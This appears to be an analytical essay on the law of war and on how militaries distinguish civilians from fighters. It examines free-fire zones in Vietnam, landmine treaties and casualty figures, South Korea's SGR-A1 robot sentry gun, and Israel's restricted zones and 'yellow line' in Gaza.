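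Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Living in a forbidden area or growing rice that a guerrilla may later eat does not count as taking part. Article 50 requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Free-fire zones in practice reversed this rule by treating any villager whose status was in doubt as a combatant. Article 50 also says that a civilian population keeps its civilian character even when some fighters live among it.

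Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Giving a warning does not remove the duty to verify. Simons likewise argues that an army cannot shift the burden onto civilians by declaring a zone free of them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has examined whether a warning can make people responsible for a risk they choose to run, but that is a separate question from whether soldiers may shoot them.

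Article 51's rule against bombarding an area as one target applies only where several clearly separate military objectives lie in a town, a village or a similar concentration of civilians. Shelling a whole inhabited valley because it contained several guerrilla camps would break the rule, but shelling a camp in an uninhabited forest would not. If the valley had really been emptied, the rule might no longer apply, but a soldier who came across a farmer there would still have to treat the farmer as a civilian.

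### The commanders' defence

Commanders had a serious practical case for free-fire zones. Their men were dying in ambushes by people they could not identify, and soldiers in the open who had to request permission to fire could lose the target or be killed. VVFH's *The Rules of Engagement in the 2nd Indochina War*, a veterans' complaint about these restrictions, states that pilots could not support troops under fire until they had clearance and had dropped warning leaflets. According to Charlie Company's *The Rules of Engagement*, Senator Barry Goldwater objected so strongly to the restrictions that he had them printed in the Congressional Record. It adds that free-fire zones remained subject to all the other rules.

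The complaint does not fit the artillery rules of January 1968, which let gunners fire on enemy forces in contact without local approval and let ground troops attack a village without warning if a warning would jeopardise their mission. A free-fire zone therefore mainly made it easier to fire at suspected or unseen targets, where the danger to bystanders was also greatest. Waiving approval was reasonable in uninhabited jungle, where the delay protected nobody, but much less so in a valley of rice farmers who had already refused to leave.

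The Viet Cong endangered villagers by operating from their homes. A defender of free-fire zones may be right to blame them for this, but it did not make the farmers of Song Ve legitimate targets. Article 51 of the 1977 protocol provides that violations by one side do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. *Air War and the Law of War* (Parks, 1990) traces a tradition from siege warfare that held the commander of a besieged city responsible for civilian deaths if he refused to surrender, but the farmers commanded nobody and had no power to surrender the valley.

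The best legal argument for individual commanders is that they should be judged by how the situation appeared to them at the time. Parks cites the German general Lothar Rendulic, who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he believed Russian troops were close behind him. They were not, but a tribunal acquitted him of that charge on those grounds. By that standard, a gunner who shelled a zone after officers had assured him it was empty may have done nothing criminal, but the men who knew the farmers were unarmed could not use this defense.

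The difficult cases are the officers in between, who received reports of dead guerrillas without weapons and asked no questions. A standard based on what an officer knew gives careless officers a reason not to find out, and the body count made it easy to avoid finding out. In August 1967, a lieutenant and a sergeant repeatedly complained to superiors that Tiger Force was killing civilians, and nobody investigated. The Blade's *Inquiry ended without justice* (2003) reports that a former battalion surgeon later told the Army that most commanders had not wanted an inquiry because they feared it would turn up war crimes. Six suspects, including an officer, escaped military prosecution because they left the Army during the eventual investigation. When the newspaper published its findings, the Pentagon declined to reopen the case. A spokesman noted that it was more than 30 years old (Taipei Times,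 2003).

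## Minefields and sentry guns on borders

The soldiers who shot the farmers in the Song Ve Valley could see that they were old and unarmed, but a typical antipersonnel mine detects only pressure on it or a pull on its tripwire. *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from the British brigadier Patrick Blagden, reports that such mines explode under about 5 to 50 kilograms of pressure, so a child's step can set one off as well as a soldier's. An anti-tank mine needs 100 to 300 kilograms, so people on foot normally don't set it off, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a farm trailer. In Mozambique in 1993, one killed all 18 people on a trailer that ran over it.

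*Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the annual report of the campaign against landmines, points out that nobody can aim a mine at a particular person. A minefield is therefore the extreme case of restricting the environment instead of improving recognition. The mine has practically no ability to recognize its target, so only the fence, the signs and the records protect civilians.

### How a lawful minefield is supposed to work

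The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its rules on mines, *Amended Protocol II* (1996), permit antipersonnel mines but require armies to either confine the danger to a limited area or limit how long it lasts.

An army must mark the edge of a minefield, put up a fence or other barrier, and have soldiers monitor the area to make sure civilians stay out. The signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and carry the word "mines" in the local language and one of the treaty's six official languages. The army must map the minefield in relation to at least two reference points and, where feasible, record the position of every mine. It must also clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces agree to maintain the protections and clear the mines themselves.

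Mines outside such an area must destroy themselves, at least 90% of them within 30 days of being laid. A back-up, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army lays 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120.

Minefields and robot cells can both be fenced, but a robot cell also has an interlock that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. A sentry who sees a child climb into a minefield can only shout, because nobody can switch off an ordinary mine.

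The protocol also excuses an army from fencing and clearing if it loses the area by force, or if direct enemy action makes the work impossible. Such an exception is hard to avoid in a treaty about war, but it means the protection can lapse just as the soldiers who know where the mines are leave. The forces that take over must protect civilians as far as they can, possibly without the minefield records. Even after active hostilities end, either side may withhold its records for security reasons while one still has troops on the other's territory.

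### Why the Ottawa Convention banned the mines instead

Blagden's study considered 26 conflicts since 1940 and found few instances of anyone using antipersonnel mines as the law or their own military doctrine required. Some of the reasons are mundane. Villagers take the fence posts and wire for houses and livestock pens. They use small metal signs to reinforce corners and large plastic ones as roof tiles. In many countries, painted stones are the only markers not worth stealing. The villagers generally know where the mines are, so they lose little by removing the fence, but refugees who return later do not know and bear the risk. Maps get lost, or become inaccurate as the soil shifts.

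Armies have neglected minefields that endangered their own men, so moral hazard cannot fully explain the neglect. In the Korean War, fences came down and soldiers wandered into minefields their own side had laid. A fence may last longer where a rich state has settled control of the land. Blagden mentions that Britain was reportedly maintaining the markings around Argentine minefields in the Falklands.

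Fear of mines can also keep people out of places that contain very few. The village of Mapulenge in Mozambique, once the centre of a community of about 10,000 people, was deserted for four years because people believed it was heavily mined. A clearance team worked there for three months and found four mines. Families had good reason to stay away, since nobody could tell them which paths were safe, but an accurate map might have let many of them go home.

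The ICRC was not a neutral client for Blagden's study, because it had already called for a ban on mines in 1994. Military experts it consulted that January had insisted that their own forces used mines responsibly and blamed irregular fighters for most of the harm. But serving and retired officers from eight countries later met and unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions, including that mines had at best marginal tactical value under demanding conditions.

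Sandoz, the ICRC's director of law, writes in *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"* that nearly half of the 51 states at the final session of the 1996 negotiations supported a total ban. The session adopted only what he called minimal restrictions. Supporters of a ban then negotiated a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The convention retains fencing as a temporary measure. Its Article 5, reprinted by National Academies Press, requires states to mark, monitor and fence their mined areas until they have destroyed all the antipersonnel mines inside. States have ten years to destroy the mines but can ask for more time.

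### Mine casualties

Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About half were children. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this the highest annual total since 2020 and attributes part of it to new use and production of antipersonnel mines. The table compares these figures with the previous year's, from Human Rights Watch (2025). The number of deaths in 2025 comes from a Norwegian news report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

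| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded casualties | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Of whom killed | 1,945 | 1,955 |
| Civilian share | 90% | 84% |
| Civilians, calculated from the share | about 5,650 | about 5,820 |

Slightly more civilians were hurt, but their share of casualties fell because casualties among fighters rose faster. The figures for both years are minimum counts, since many incidents in war zones go unrecorded.

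The totals also include unexploded shells and other leftover ordnance, so perfect fences around every minefield would have prevented only some of these casualties. Armed groups that make their own mines are also unlikely to put up the required warning signs.

Casualties in Syria rose by more than 50%, to 1,602, in the year after the Assad government fell, as large numbers of displaced civilians returned. Many of the returnees had been safe from the mines only because the war had kept them away.

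### Five countries leave the treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these five exits the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The convention still has 162 members.

All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, explains that the five also wanted to leave while they lawfully could, because a member already at war cannot withdraw until the war ends. Ukraine is in that position. It has used antipersonnel mines while still a member, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the other members say the treaty does not allow.

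The military case for leaving the Ottawa Convention is weaker than the legal one. ICDS credits dense Russian minefields with helping to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, but that doesn't show how much antipersonnel mines added, and the convention never banned anti-vehicle mines. The British general Hugh Beach told Parliament in 1995 that antipersonnel mines made anti-tank minefields only marginally more useful. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, two ICRC weapons specialists, Tollefsen and Evans, argue that new technology has since made antipersonnel mines much less relevant. Yet both armies in Ukraine, which have ample recent experience, still lay them.

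The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus. They plan to add antipersonnel mines only if fighting starts, and Poland has a similar programme. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also intend to manufacture new mines. The five countries' plans for marking minefields are less clear than their plans for when to lay them, but all five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its rules on fences, signs and records apply to them again.

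Waiting until fighting starts to lay mines spares civilians the danger in peacetime. But soldiers would then have to put up fences and record the mines' positions in the middle of an invasion, and Blagden found that armies rarely did this properly. If they laid the mines now, they would have time to fence and map them, but farmers and hikers would be near them even in peacetime. Surveying the sites and storing the fencing in advance would partly solve the problem.

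### The sentry gun in the Korean Demilitarized Zone

The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention either, arguing that it still needed antipersonnel mines in Korea. The Demilitarized Zone, or DMZ, is a strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide that has separated the two Koreas since the 1953 armistice. Besides fences, soldiers and mines, South Korea has tried guarding it with a robot gun, Samsung's SGR-A1.

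The gun can do much more than a mine. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that looks for patterns such as a human shape. Together they can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. The system alerts an operator, can issue a spoken warning, and can recognise a person who drops a weapon and raises their hands. Its machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Early descriptions differed on the warning, and The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) found no sign that the system could give one.

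The gun is commonly reported to demand a password at close range. The password separates South Korean soldiers on duty from everyone else, but it cannot distinguish an attacker from a defector or a lost farmer, because none of them would know it.

Reports also conflict on whether the gun could fire without human approval. Samsung said that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a company spokesman repeated in 2010 that the robot could not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also says that the gun fires if a human grants the command. Velez-Green argues that it could fire without approval, citing a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations. He also cites a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's design team that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about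 shooting. He infers that the robot could make that decision itself, but an engineer could say the same of a gun that always waited for a human.

The number of reports does not settle the matter, because journalists often repeat one another. Velez-Green himself concludes that nobody can be sure. He adds that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an autonomous mode, given the bad press. That makes their denials less informative, but it does not show that they were false. The hardware may have been able to fire by itself without the army ever permitting it to.

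The deployment is also poorly documented. The Register expected the guns to be in place by the end of 2007, but Velez-Green dates the first reported test in the DMZ to 2010 and mentions reports in 2015 that several units were operational. It is unclear how many South Korea installed or whether any remain.

### Is everyone in the zone an enemy?

The gun's detectors could establish that somebody was there, and the person's presence in the zone was supposed to show that they were hostile. Velez-Green writes that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians, and that most North Korean refugees go through China instead. Anyone who gets within range of the gun is therefore "reasonably presumed" to be a combatant, and Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy.

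The claim about civilians is not quite true. The village of Daeseong-dong lies inside the southern half of the DMZ, where fewer than 200 people live and farm under military protection. South Korea knows exactly where they are and need not point a gun at their fields, so the village is a manageable exception. People who arrive unannounced are harder to deal with:

- **October 2012:** a North Korean soldier climbed the border fences on the east coast without being noticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to surrender.
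- **September 2013:** South Korean soldiers shot dead a South Korean man who was trying to swim north across the Imjin River, near the DMZ, after he ignored orders to turn back.
- **November 2017:** a North Korean soldier ran across the line at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him. South Korean soldiers crawled out and dragged him to safety.
- **June 2024:** about 20 North Korean soldiers, most of them carrying tools, crossed the line in the middle of the DMZ. The South fired warning shots and they went back. Its military judged that they had probably strayed, since undergrowth hid the line.
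- **July 2025:** an unarmed North Korean man crossed on foot. South Korean troops watched him, made contact and guided him out, which took about 20 hours.
- **October 2025:** a North Korean soldier crossed the central part of the border, and South Korean troops took him into custody.

These are only the incidents that became public, so they are not a fair sample of everyone who has entered. North Korea has also sent commandos and spies across the border, particularly in the 1960s. But judging by the recent incidents, somebody walking south alone is more likely to want asylum than to be part of an invasion. Heavy fortification may strengthen that tendency by deterring most people who lack a powerful reason to cross. The presumption that anyone who enters is an enemy would be far more reliable during an invasion, when hundreds of armed people might be advancing at once.

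Knowing that someone is an enemy soldier also does not settle whether to shoot. The men who crossed in 2012 and 2017 were both enemy soldiers who wanted to surrender. The law of war forbids attacking someone who is clearly surrendering, and it requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. The SGR-A1's ability to recognise raised hands is therefore valuable, but it helps only people who know to raise them, and the man who climbed the fences in 2012 had not seen anyone to surrender to.

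South Korea has good reasons to keep checking whom it is shooting at. It regards North Koreans as its own citizens, and defectors bring useful intelligence. If it killed a defector, the North and the United Nations Command, which supervises the armistice in the South, might well notice, so the killing would be harder to hide than that of a farmer in a Vietnamese free-fire zone. The death in 2013 shows that human guards also shoot people who pose no evident threat, but those guards at least had to decide to shoot. An operator who fires by remote control, as Israeli soldiers can along the Gaza fence, must also decide, but may stop looking carefully if orders say that everyone on the screen is hostile.

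### Can a robot gun prevent a war?

Campaigners such as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control fear that governments will go to war more readily if machines take the risks. Velez-Green thinks the SGR-A1 would have the opposite effect. He argues that leaders start wars when they expect to gain from them, so a stronger defence makes an attack less attractive. Unlike human sentries, the gun doesn't get tired, bored or frightened. Operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up if attackers came in waves or at several places at once, and Seoul is only 35 miles from the border. He concludes that a supervised gun that fired by itself would deter North Korea better than one that needed approval for each shot.

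He accepts that such a gun might shoot an innocent person before its supervisor could intervene. Disabling it then would prevent a massacre but not the first deaths. He would therefore allow it only where civilians do not go, and he says it would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border. He also wants defensive guns to be stationary and short-ranged, so that neighbours can see they are useless for conquest.

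That last condition partly answers the campaigners' fear, since a government cannot invade another country with a gun fixed to the ground. But The Register pointed out that ordinary infantry weapons, as well as tanks and artillery, could easily destroy a fixed machine-gun post, and that in a full-scale attack the SGR-A1 would be useful mainly as a "sacrificial tripwire". North Korea already faces a large army with American support, so a few more machine guns seem unlikely to deter it, whether people or machines fire them.

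A tripwire still has some value, because it buys time for reinforcements to arrive. But most of that value comes from the cameras and the alarm, which work just as well if a human has to approve each shot. Automatic fire helps mainly when operators are overwhelmed, which is also when the presumption of hostility is most reliable. An army could require human approval on ordinary days and switch to automatic fire once an invasion began. Velez-Green's best reply would be that a surprise attack might overrun the guns before anyone made the switch, and that even a few seconds' delay can matter against a sniper. South Korea would have to weigh those risks against the danger that automatic fire poses to people who cross in peacetime.

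His argument also concerns wars that somebody chooses to start, but a border shooting can escalate even if neither government wants a war. In June 2024, South Korean guards fired warning shots at the soldiers with tools, who turned back. A gun set to treat every human in the DMZ as an enemy, and to fire without anyone's approval, might have killed several of them, and North Korea would have had to decide how to respond.

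## The restricted zone inside Gaza

Israel has enforced a restricted zone on the Gaza side of its border fence since 2000. Unlike the Korean DMZ, which has almost no residents, this zone includes fields, schools and homes. Gaza is a strip of 365 square kilometres between Israel, Egypt and the Mediterranean. Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that took control there in 2007, and smaller groups have fired rockets from the land near the fence, planted explosives on it and attacked Israeli patrols. Farmers work the same land, so soldiers have had to tell them from fighters for more than two decades. The zone has partly been a way to avoid having to make that distinction.

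### Farmland along the fence

In 1994, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed on a security perimeter 1,000 metres wide inside Gaza, where Palestinian police would stop people from crossing into Israel. The perimeter was only partly in place when the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in September 2000, and Israel has set the limits alone since then. *Between the Fence and a Hard Place* (2010), a study by the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) and World Food Programme (WFP), reconstructed those limits from 101 interviews and group discussions, mostly with people who lived or worked nearby. Until November 2008, Israeli soldiers generally kept people 300 metres from the fence. When a truce with Hamas collapsed that month, the soldiers began to enforce the restrictions up to 1,000 metres away, and up to 1,500 metres in some places.

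The wider zone covered 17% of Gaza and about 35% of its farmland. The study estimated that it affected 113,000 people on land, or 7.5% of the population. This count includes families who owned land in the zone and families with a child at one of the seven schools there, so it is much larger than the number of people who risked their lives by entering on any given day.

Israel never published the boundary. In May 2009, its air force dropped thousands of leaflets warning people to stay 300 metres from the fence, while soldiers were enforcing the restrictions three to five times as far away. A farmer who obeyed the leaflet and worked 800 metres from the fence could still come under fire. COGAT, the Israeli military body that deals with Palestinian civil affairs, confirmed the limits when OCHA presented its own estimate, so the army did know roughly where they were. An army may prefer a vague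 boundary because people who don't know where the danger starts tend to stay further back, and attackers cannot wait just outside it. But farmers who stay further back have less land to work.

Farmers had to work out the rules from experience. They told the researchers that men were at greater risk, and that it was also dangerous to go in a group of four to six, bring a donkey cart, wear a veil, or enter in fog or between dusk and dawn. Soldiers apparently treated people differently based on crude cues about who might be a fighter. Civilians responded by trying to look harmless. On 15 May 2010, 200 to 300 people were collecting rubble for recycling near the fence, and many of them displayed white cloths, taking on part of the soldiers' job of recognition at their own risk. One of them, 22-year-old Mohammed Abu Wardeh, was climbing out of a shallow pit about 400 metres from the fence when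 a bullet went through his leg. An ambulance crew refused to enter the zone, so he left it on a donkey cart.

Soldiers usually fired only warning shots. According to OCHA's casualty records, Israeli forces killed 22 civilians and injured 146 in the restricted areas, including fishing grounds off the coast, from mid-January 2009 to the end of July 2010. Clashes in or near the zone killed 41 Palestinian militants and four Israeli soldiers over the same period. Civilians made up about a third of the Palestinian dead and more than four-fifths of the wounded. Fighters did use the zone, as the army said, but a soldier who assumed that everyone in it was a fighter would often have been wrong.

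Several times a week, the army also sent in bulldozers, which levelled orchards, greenhouses and, by farmers' accounts, any crop taller than about 80 centimetres. Removing cover lets a soldier see a person from further away, though it doesn't show who the person is. Many farmers switched to wheat and barley, which generally stay below that height but earned a fraction of what the original crops had. OCHA and WFP estimated that replacing the property destroyed over five years would cost $308 million.

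Israel justified the restrictions as protection for its soldiers and civilians against a real threat. Rockets and mortars from Gaza had killed 11 Israeli civilians in five years. The UN agencies cited the International Court of Justice's view that Israel had a right, and even a duty, to protect its citizens within the law. But they objected that live fire near an unannounced boundary was incompatible with the duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Announcing the boundary would have been an obvious precaution.

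The zone later shrank in practice, again without an announcement. The nearest thing to a visible boundary was a road that Hamas had built in mid-2015, about 200 to 300 metres from the fence. Farmers used it as a guide and felt fairly safe behind it, according to an OCHA factsheet of August 2018. Between the end of the 2014 war and the summer of 2018, two farmers died near the fence and at least 26 were injured, not counting casualties in demonstrations and clashes. That suggests a much lower risk than in 2009 and 2010, although the earlier figures cover all civilians.

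The lull ended with mass protests at the fence. Between 30 March and 31 July 2018, Israeli forces killed 164 Palestinians there and injured more than 17,000, in protests, hostilities and other incidents, while Palestinians killed one Israeli soldier. Israel cited attempts to breach the fence, along with rockets, tunnels and explosives. OCHA cited the standard for law enforcement, under which soldiers may shoot only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The law of war is more permissive, because it allows soldiers to attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Whichever standard applies at the fence, soldiers may not shoot a civilian merely for being in the restricted zone.

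### Remote-controlled guns

Soldiers often fired on people in the zone by remote control from another building. Patrols along the fence had frequently come under attack, and around 2004, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), Israel developed an unmanned armoured tower called Sentry-Tech, also known as See-Shoot. It was about 15 feet tall, with cameras and a machine gun under a cover at the top. The towers stood several hundred metres apart, and their guns could hit targets up to 1.5 kilometres away, the width of the zone at its widest point.

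Egozi, in *Automated border*, calls See-Shoot a type of robotic sniper, but explains that it sends pictures to an operations room, where people identify the target and fire. Unlike reports about South Korea's SGR-A1, reports about these guns do not conflict on this point. OCHA and WFP, drawing partly on the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, describe the procedure. Lookouts, all women, watched the screens and proposed targets. Their battalion commander decided whether a target was "incriminated", and so whether the operator could open fire. Authorisation took less than two minutes. The operator then pressed a button to uncover the gun, aimed it with a joystick, and heard the shots over a live audio feed.

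That delay helps to explain why an army would want a wide zone. Somebody running at four metres per second covers 300 metres in 75 seconds, possibly before the commander has decided anything, but needs more than four minutes to cover 1,000 metres. Lookouts could use the extra time to see whether the person is armed, turns back or starts digging. A wide zone can therefore support recognition as well as replace it. But it protects civilians only if soldiers use the time to look, and a wider zone also takes in more civilians.

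On 7 October 2023, Hamas led thousands of fighters across the fence. They killed 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that the attackers used drones of a kind sold online to disable the cameras and remote guns. The Middle East Institute, relying partly on footage that Hamas's armed wing released, describes drones dropping explosives on communications towers and into some gun turrets while snipers shot at cameras. According to The Australian Jewish News' *Gaza fence limitations*, four senior Israeli security officials told The New York Times that the army had relied too heavily on the remote-controlled fence. These initial assessments agree on how the guns failed.

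The failure is a weak argument for guns that fire without human approval, because a gun with a wrecked camera cannot find a target, whether a person or software controls it. Automatic fire might have helped where the gun still worked and only its link to the operations room was down, but it would have carried the same peacetime risk as on the Korean border. Israel instead concluded that the zone the attackers had crossed, only about 300 metres deep, had been too shallow.

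### The wartime buffer

Israel invaded Gaza later that month and began clearing a deeper strip along the inside of the fence. By December 2024 the strip extended 800 to 1,500 metres into Gaza, according to *Israeli soldiers describe clearance of 'kill zone' on Gaza's edge* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia. Israel says it needs the buffer to prevent another attack like the one on 7 October.

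Public knowledge of the rules for shooting in the zone comes largely from soldiers' testimony. Breaking the Silence's *The Perimeter* (2025) collects accounts from soldiers who served there, mainly between the end of 2023 and early 2024. Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans, interviews soldiers and says it verifies every account before publication. It withheld the soldiers' names for this report. The group also campaigns openly to end Israel's occupation.

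The soldiers said they had destroyed homes, factories, orchards and fields. The Irish Times' *Gaza's 'death zone'* (2025) cites their claim that the operation entirely reshaped about 16% of Gaza. The restricted area covered a similar share, 17%, in 2010. But by 2018 farmers had been returning to much of that earlier zone, whereas the army razed the new one and barred all Palestinians from it.

Accounts of whom soldiers could shoot vary. According to The Jerusalem Post, an armoured corps captain said the army would decide on a line and treat anyone who crossed it as a threat. The captain also said there were no clear rules of engagement and that company and battalion commanders could set their own. A staff sergeant-major described orders to shoot adult men dead and to fire to drive women and children away. A warrant officer who served in northern Gaza in early 2024 told Breaking the Silence,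 "There are no innocents", and asked what business anybody had coming within 500 metres of the tank. The orders the sergeant-major described use age and sex as a stand-in for hostility, a very crude form of recognition, while the warrant officer's view makes recognition unnecessary.

According to the sergeant-major, reservists also wondered whether anyone had told Palestinians that the area was off limits, and they had no answer. In response to the report, the army said that it warns civilians in areas of military activity, acts only against military targets and follows international law.

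The testimony is good evidence that some units had such orders and weaker evidence of how many did. The report quotes just over ten soldiers, and soldiers who agree to talk to a campaigning group are unlikely to be typical. Their anonymity makes particular incidents hard to check. Still, The Guardian's *Israel military razed Gaza perimeter land to create ‘kill zone’, soldiers say* reports that the newspaper interviewed four of them itself and that they corroborated the accounts. Amnesty International separately used satellite images and videos posted by soldiers to identify a newly cleared strip about 1 to 1.8 kilometres wide along Gaza's eastern edge. That confirms the demolition but not the soldiers' orders. The testimony also doesn't include a count of the people who died in the strip.

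Some of the demolition had an evident military reason. A sergeant-major recalled finding clear signs of militant use, including hostages' belongings, in at least a few dozen of the hundreds of houses the soldiers demolished. The warrant officer gave a much broader reason, that someone could shoot at the fence from any building overlooking it. The law of war allows an occupying army to destroy property only where military operations make it absolutely necessary, and the case for destroying a building that someone might shoot from is far weaker than the case for destroying a house that fighters have used. Amnesty International wants an investigation into wanton destruction and collective punishment as war crimes. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), in a report covering November 2024 to October 2025, found that the methodical destruction of entire neighbourhoods, together with attacks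 and the denial of aid, appeared to aim at a permanent demographic shift, and said this raised concerns over ethnic cleansing.

The captain said there was no system of accountability in general. That may matter as much as the orders themselves, because mistakes could go uncounted, as they did in Vietnam.

### The yellow line

A US-brokered ceasefire in October 2025 left Israeli troops in control of 53% of Gaza (deHahn, 2026, *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding Israeli occupation*). The army marks the boundary of that area, the "yellow line", with yellow concrete blocks. Hamas kept control of a coastal strip to the west. According to *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line* (Farge, 2026), the blocks are spaced out and the army has frequently moved them deeper into Hamas-controlled territory.

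In July 2026, UN News (2026) reported that access was restricted in about 65% of Gaza, with most of that area closed to residents. Reports differ on what has happened since. UN News' *UN rights office warns of deepening displacement 'nightmare' in Gaza* (2026), from the end of October, describes control of 70% of Gaza as Israel's stated aim, while deHahn reports that Israel already controls that much. Going from 53% to 70% would add about 62 square kilometres, as much land as the whole restricted area covered in 2010.

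The line often moves with little notice. In June, Xinhua's *Israeli attacks, "Yellow Line" expansion force Gazans to flee homes* (2026) reported that dozens of families in eastern Gaza City had fled after troops placed new blocks to the west, many without their tents or belongings. In late July, residents and Hamas officials told Reuters that the line had advanced in at least five places within days. In Reuters' *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (2026), Assem Dawla, who was loading mattresses onto a truck, said it was the seventh or eighth time his family had been forced to leave a shelter since the war began. In October, the UN human rights office documented further advances in four places.

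A moving line undermines the main argument for presuming that people inside a zone are hostile. If everyone knows where a fixed boundary is, anyone who crosses it has chosen to, and that choice may be some evidence of intent. When the line moves past a family in a tent, their presence on the wrong side is not evidence of intent. The same is true of a driver whose usual road has become part of the boundary. +972 Magazine's *‘Where are the mediators?’* reports that Mohammed Suleiman nearly died in early May while travelling along Gaza's main north-south road to visit his parents.

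The line was also still not clearly marked on the ground in January, according to a UN update on ReliefWeb. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territories, told Farge that nobody knew exactly where it ran or when it moved. Marking a minefield this poorly would break the treaty rules on mines.

Israeli officials describe the land Israel holds as a buffer against militant attacks, and the army says it fires near the line to thwart such threats. Militants killed four Israeli soldiers between the ceasefire and late May 2026, so troops were still in danger.

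### Counting deaths near the line

In December 2025, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was reporting attacks on people who approached the line, according to UN News (2025). His office has since published several counts, which look inconsistent at first. The most detailed, which Farge reported, includes 453 verified killings across Gaza between the ceasefire and 5 February 2026. Of these, 152 were near the line, where the dead were 102 men, 15 women, 24 boys and 11 girls.

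OHCHR's *Palestine* (2026) reports at least 224 killings near the line or east of it, and 347 far from it, by 27 February. The Humanitarian Country Team's *Expansion of areas under Israeli control in Gaza endangers civilians*, a joint statement by UN agencies and aid groups, gives 196 by early April. UN News' *Israeli attacks on Gaza intensify amid surge of West Bank settler violence* gives a total of 685 for all of Gaza by mid-April.

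| Period | Type of count | Near the line | All of Gaza | Share near the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire to 5 February | Verified | 152 | 453 | 34% |
| Ceasefire to 27 February | Recorded | 224 | 571 | 39% |
| Ceasefire to April | Verified | 196 | 685 | 29% |
| 13 to 20 July | Recorded | at most 23 | 57 | at most 40% |

The count of 224 is higher than the later count of 196 because the office "recorded" the first and "verified" the second, and verification presumably takes more evidence and time. The recorded count also explicitly includes deaths east of the line, inside the area that Israel holds. At the earlier rate of about 1.3 verified deaths a day, the extra 22 days in February would explain only 28 of the 72 additional deaths between the counts of 152 and 224. In the April row, the count near the line stops slightly earlier than the count for all of Gaza, so 29% is probably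 a little low.

For July, the UN said only that 34 of the 57 people had died far from the line. Some of the other 23 may have died in places it could not classify.

On all these counts, about a third of the killings since the ceasefire happened near the line, and most happened elsewhere. The office's total has kept rising, reaching 1,076 by 12 October, according to *UN documents killings of 1,076 Palestinians in Gaza since ceasefire last October* (2026), from the Palestinian news agency WAFA. If the share near the line stayed between 29% and 39%, it would now amount to roughly 310 to 420 people, but this extrapolation is unverified. *Gaza ceasefire has not stopped Israeli 'genocidal acts', UN commission says* (Massoud, 2026) still gave the number as at least 196 in late October, including 43 children, which appears to be the April count.

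These counts are of Palestinians, some of whom may have been fighters. They include people killed by shelling and air strikes, so soldiers did not shoot all of them for crossing the line. About 69% of the 196 people killed near the line were adult men, compared with about 59% of the 685 people killed across Gaza. The higher share near the line could reflect orders to shoot men and drive others away. It could also reflect more men than women going near the line, or a larger share of fighters among the dead there, so the figures alone cannot show what orders the soldiers had.

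Sunghay said the information raised serious concerns that soldiers were killing presumed civilians simply for being close to the line, which would be unlawful killing and therefore a war crime. Some of those killed appeared to have been going about daily activities. By the end of October, his office was saying that Israeli forces appeared to treat the line as a kill zone. It also called on Israel to stop forcibly transferring Palestinians within Gaza, which it described as a war crime.

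### An order to arrest instead of shoot

In June 2026, Israeli officers serving on the line described its firing rules to the news site ynet (Green Shaulov, 2026, *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*). One said that the battalion commander used to tell troops they could shoot to kill any adult who crossed. The officers said that Brigadier General Liron Batito, who commands the Gaza Division, had recently replaced this rule with a suspect-arrest procedure, in which soldiers normally call on a person to stop and fire a warning shot before aiming at the legs. They said the procedure would now end, at most, with a shot to the knees.

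This testimony also comes from unnamed soldiers, but their motive was nearly the opposite of the one critics might suspect in the Breaking the Silence witnesses. Several of the officers objected to the new procedure and wanted the old order back, so they had no obvious reason to invent an order that would embarrass the army. Their account resembles what soldiers had said about the wartime buffer more than two years earlier.

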